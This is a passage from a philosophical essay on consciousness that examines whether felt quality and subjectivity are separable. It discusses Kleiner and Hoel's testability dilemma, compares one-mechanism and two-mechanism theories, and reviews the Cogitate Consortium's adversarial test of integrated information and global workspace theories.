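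This difficulty comes from what people count as a possible experience, and Kleiner and Hoel's strict dependence is a separate problem. To reach strict dependence from co-definition, a theorist has to add more premises:

1. Every felt quality is there for a subject.
2. Being there for a subject is the same as being accessible to her.
3. So every felt quality is accessible.
4. Whatever is accessible to her is something she can report, and the theory predicts her experience from what she can report.

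The premise about subjects comes from defining the qualitative and subjective sides of experience together. Signorelli and colleagues add the premise about access when they match subjective processes with access consciousness. Kleiner and Hoel say that strict dependence arises whenever researchers investigate a theory in which access consciousness determines phenomenal consciousness. Hoel raises the same objection to Dennett's claim that global accessibility is consciousness.

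That claim is too strong if access means only that a content is *ready* for use, since someone can be ready to name a letter and never name it. Sperling's experiment with tones measured this readiness. A theorist could therefore use brain activity to predict which letters were available, and an experiment like Sperling's could show that the prediction was wrong.

A theorist who equates experience with access could change what counts as access to fit each result. Amir and colleagues' participants denied hearing a hiss, then often recognised it. The theorist could say that they had access to the hiss all along, because they recognised it, or that they had neither access nor experience while it played, because they denied hearing it. Unless she chooses between these explanations in advance, neither the denial nor the recognition can count against her theory. Cohen and Dennett complain that theories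 separating experience from access are untestable, but equating the two can also make a theory untestable.

### One mechanism or two?

Theories of consciousness usually explain which content an experience has and what makes it conscious, but they seldom mention for-me-ness. If being conscious means there is something it is like for a subject to have the experience, we can ask whether a theory explains quality and subjectivity by one mechanism or two.

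Signorelli, Cea and Prentner explain that integrated information theory identifies the structure of an experience with a single cause–effect structure in a physical system. The form of this structure accounts for what the experience is like. The theory also treats the structure as existing in and of itself, and not only for something else, which is the closest the theory comes to a subject. Since the same structure accounts for both, nothing can be removed that would leave the quality without the subject.

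On global workspace theory, specialised parts of the brain process colours, faces and so on, and a content becomes conscious when a network that includes the prefrontal cortex broadcasts it widely. Processing and broadcast are two mechanisms, but it doesn't follow that qualities can be unconscious, because a workspace theorist could say that information about a face has no felt quality until it is broadcast. The qualitative and subjective sides would then be separable only in concept, as in Prinz's theory.

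Recurrent processing theory, which includes Lamme's account of vision, can be read as having one mechanism or two. It has two if the quality of an experience forms before signals return to earlier areas, as Polák and Marvan propose, and one if it doesn't.

On some higher-order theories, the prefrontal cortex supplies the content of visual experience, so the same representation explains both the felt quality and its being there for the subject. Rosenthal's theory also explains felt quality this way, though it allows unfelt qualities too. On other higher-order theories, the back of the brain supplies the content and the prefrontal cortex only makes it conscious. These theories have two mechanisms, so they fit the dual view more easily.

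### The Cogitate test

In 2025, the Cogitate Consortium published a direct test of integrated information theory and global workspace theory. Supporters of both theories had agreed with neutral researchers on the predictions, the methods and what would count as failure. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues published the plan in 2023 in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. The neutral researchers collected and analysed the data.

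Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, report results from 256 people. The researchers scanned 120 of them with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which shows where the brain is active. They recorded from another 102 with magnetoencephalography, which measures magnetic fields outside the head and is better at showing when the brain is active. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls.

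Participants saw clear pictures of faces, objects, letters and invented letter-like shapes, one at a time. There were 20 examples of each kind, shown facing left, right or forwards for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. In some blocks, participants looked out for two items such as one face and one object, which made the letters and invented shapes irrelevant to the task. In other blocks, they looked out for a letter and an invented shape, so the faces and objects were irrelevant. Brain activity that was the same in both kinds of block was therefore less likely to reflect the task.

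| Question | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold the content? | Mainly at the back. The results agreed. | In the prefrontal cortex too. The results agreed for category, but the evidence for orientation was weak and there was none for identity. |
| How does it keep the content in mind? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture. This happened at 25 of 657 electrodes, enough to pass. | The prefrontal cortex responds when the picture appears and again when it goes. None of 655 electrodes showed this pattern. |
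| How do areas communicate? | Areas at the back stay synchronised throughout. The researchers found only brief synchrony. | The prefrontal cortex briefly synchronises with areas that respond to faces or objects. The planned analysis didn't show this, but a later exploratory one did. |

In the patients with electrodes, a computer program distinguished faces from objects with more than 95 per cent accuracy using activity at the back of the brain, and about 70 per cent using prefrontal activity. It could also identify which way a face was pointing from activity at the back, but not from prefrontal activity. Adding the prefrontal data to the data from the back did not improve its performance.

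Ferrante and colleagues consider the lack of lasting synchrony the most direct challenge to integrated information theory. Against global workspace theory, they stress the lack of a prefrontal response when the picture vanished. The participants' experience had clearly changed, and weak measurements are unlikely to explain the missing response, because the same method picked up such responses in visual areas. The researchers did not declare a winner, and they acknowledge that supporters could keep the core of either theory and change their view of which brain areas are involved. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a 2026 review, notes that workspace theorists have published their own interpretation of the data.

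This was a real test despite Kleiner and Hoel's dilemma, because both theories made predictions that could fail, and some did. The researchers also reversed the usual order by taking the experience as known, since anyone would see a clear picture of a face, and checking whether the predicted brain activity occurred. Kleiner and Hoel proved that a mismatch occurs in this order exactly when one occurs in the usual order. Substitutions remain possible, but that matters more for the theories' general claims about any physical system than for claims about human brains.

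The experiment did not vary quality and subjectivity separately. The researchers varied the pictures' category, identity and orientation, which all belong to the content, and how long each experience lasted. They confirmed with a surprise memory test in a separate experiment that people consciously saw the pictures, even those irrelevant to the task. So there was something it was like for the person to see each picture, and nothing in the design changed that. If Searle is right that seeing changes the form of an existing conscious field, the experiment showed how the brain changes that form.

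The results still bear on theories with two mechanisms. Researchers could hardly find the direction of a face in the prefrontal cortex, which is surprising if that region supplies the content of visual experience. As Ferrante and colleagues point out, this is a problem for higher-order theories that say it does. It is much less of a problem if the content stays at the back of the brain and prefrontal activity only makes it conscious, although the experiment gives no direct evidence that prefrontal activity does this.

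*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, February 2026) describes a plan for testing the same two theories in monkeys and mice, but contains no results. Ferrante and colleagues had hoped that animal studies would add recordings from single cells, which their own data lacked. Such recordings could show the mechanisms in much finer detail, but the animals can't say whether an experience seems to be theirs. The Cogitate team has also released *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception*, which lets others reanalyse part of the 2025 experiment but doesn't add a new way of varying its conditions.

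### Three designs and three positions

To help decide whether quality and subjectivity are separable, a test would have to change something the three positions disagree about. The concept-only and dual views, unlike the unitary view, hold that one process selects a quality and another makes it conscious. Only the dual view allows the quality to occur without the second process.

Researchers who vary the content of experience, as the Cogitate researchers did, might find a process that stays the same whether a person sees red or blue. The concept-only and dual views lead us to expect such a process. But a unitarist can accept it too, since the shared process may be unable to occur without some quality.

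Experiments that change reported awareness while holding performance fixed bear more directly on the dispute. If the reports are accurate, all three positions predict the same answers and button presses. The concept-only and dual views also predict the same brain activity, and differ only over whether the activity that remains when reported awareness is lost has a quality. To decide between them, researchers would need a sign of quality that doesn't depend on report or on the ability to tell things apart.

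Meditation and depersonalisation may change the sense of self, which affects whether an experience seems to be one's own. None of the three positions says that every felt quality must come with a sense of ownership, so all three can accept a patient's report that her pain seems like somebody else's. They also agree that a felt quality must occur for someone, so finding one that occurred for nobody would count against all of them.

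| Design | Unitary view | Concept-only view | Dual view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the content, for example from red to blue | The quality changes and is there for the person throughout. One process takes a different form. | The quality changes and is there for the person throughout. The selecting process changes, and the process that makes it conscious can stay the same. | As on the concept-only view. |
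| Change reported awareness while performance stays fixed | If awareness really disappears, so does the quality. Information without any quality guides the answers. | The selecting process continues, but there is no quality while the other process is missing. | The quality remains and helps to guide the answers, but the person doesn't feel it. |
| Change the sense of self | Qualities may seem strange or not one's own, but they are still there for the person. | As on the unitary view. | Felt qualities are still there for the person. Unfelt qualities may occur too, but not because the sense of self has changed. |
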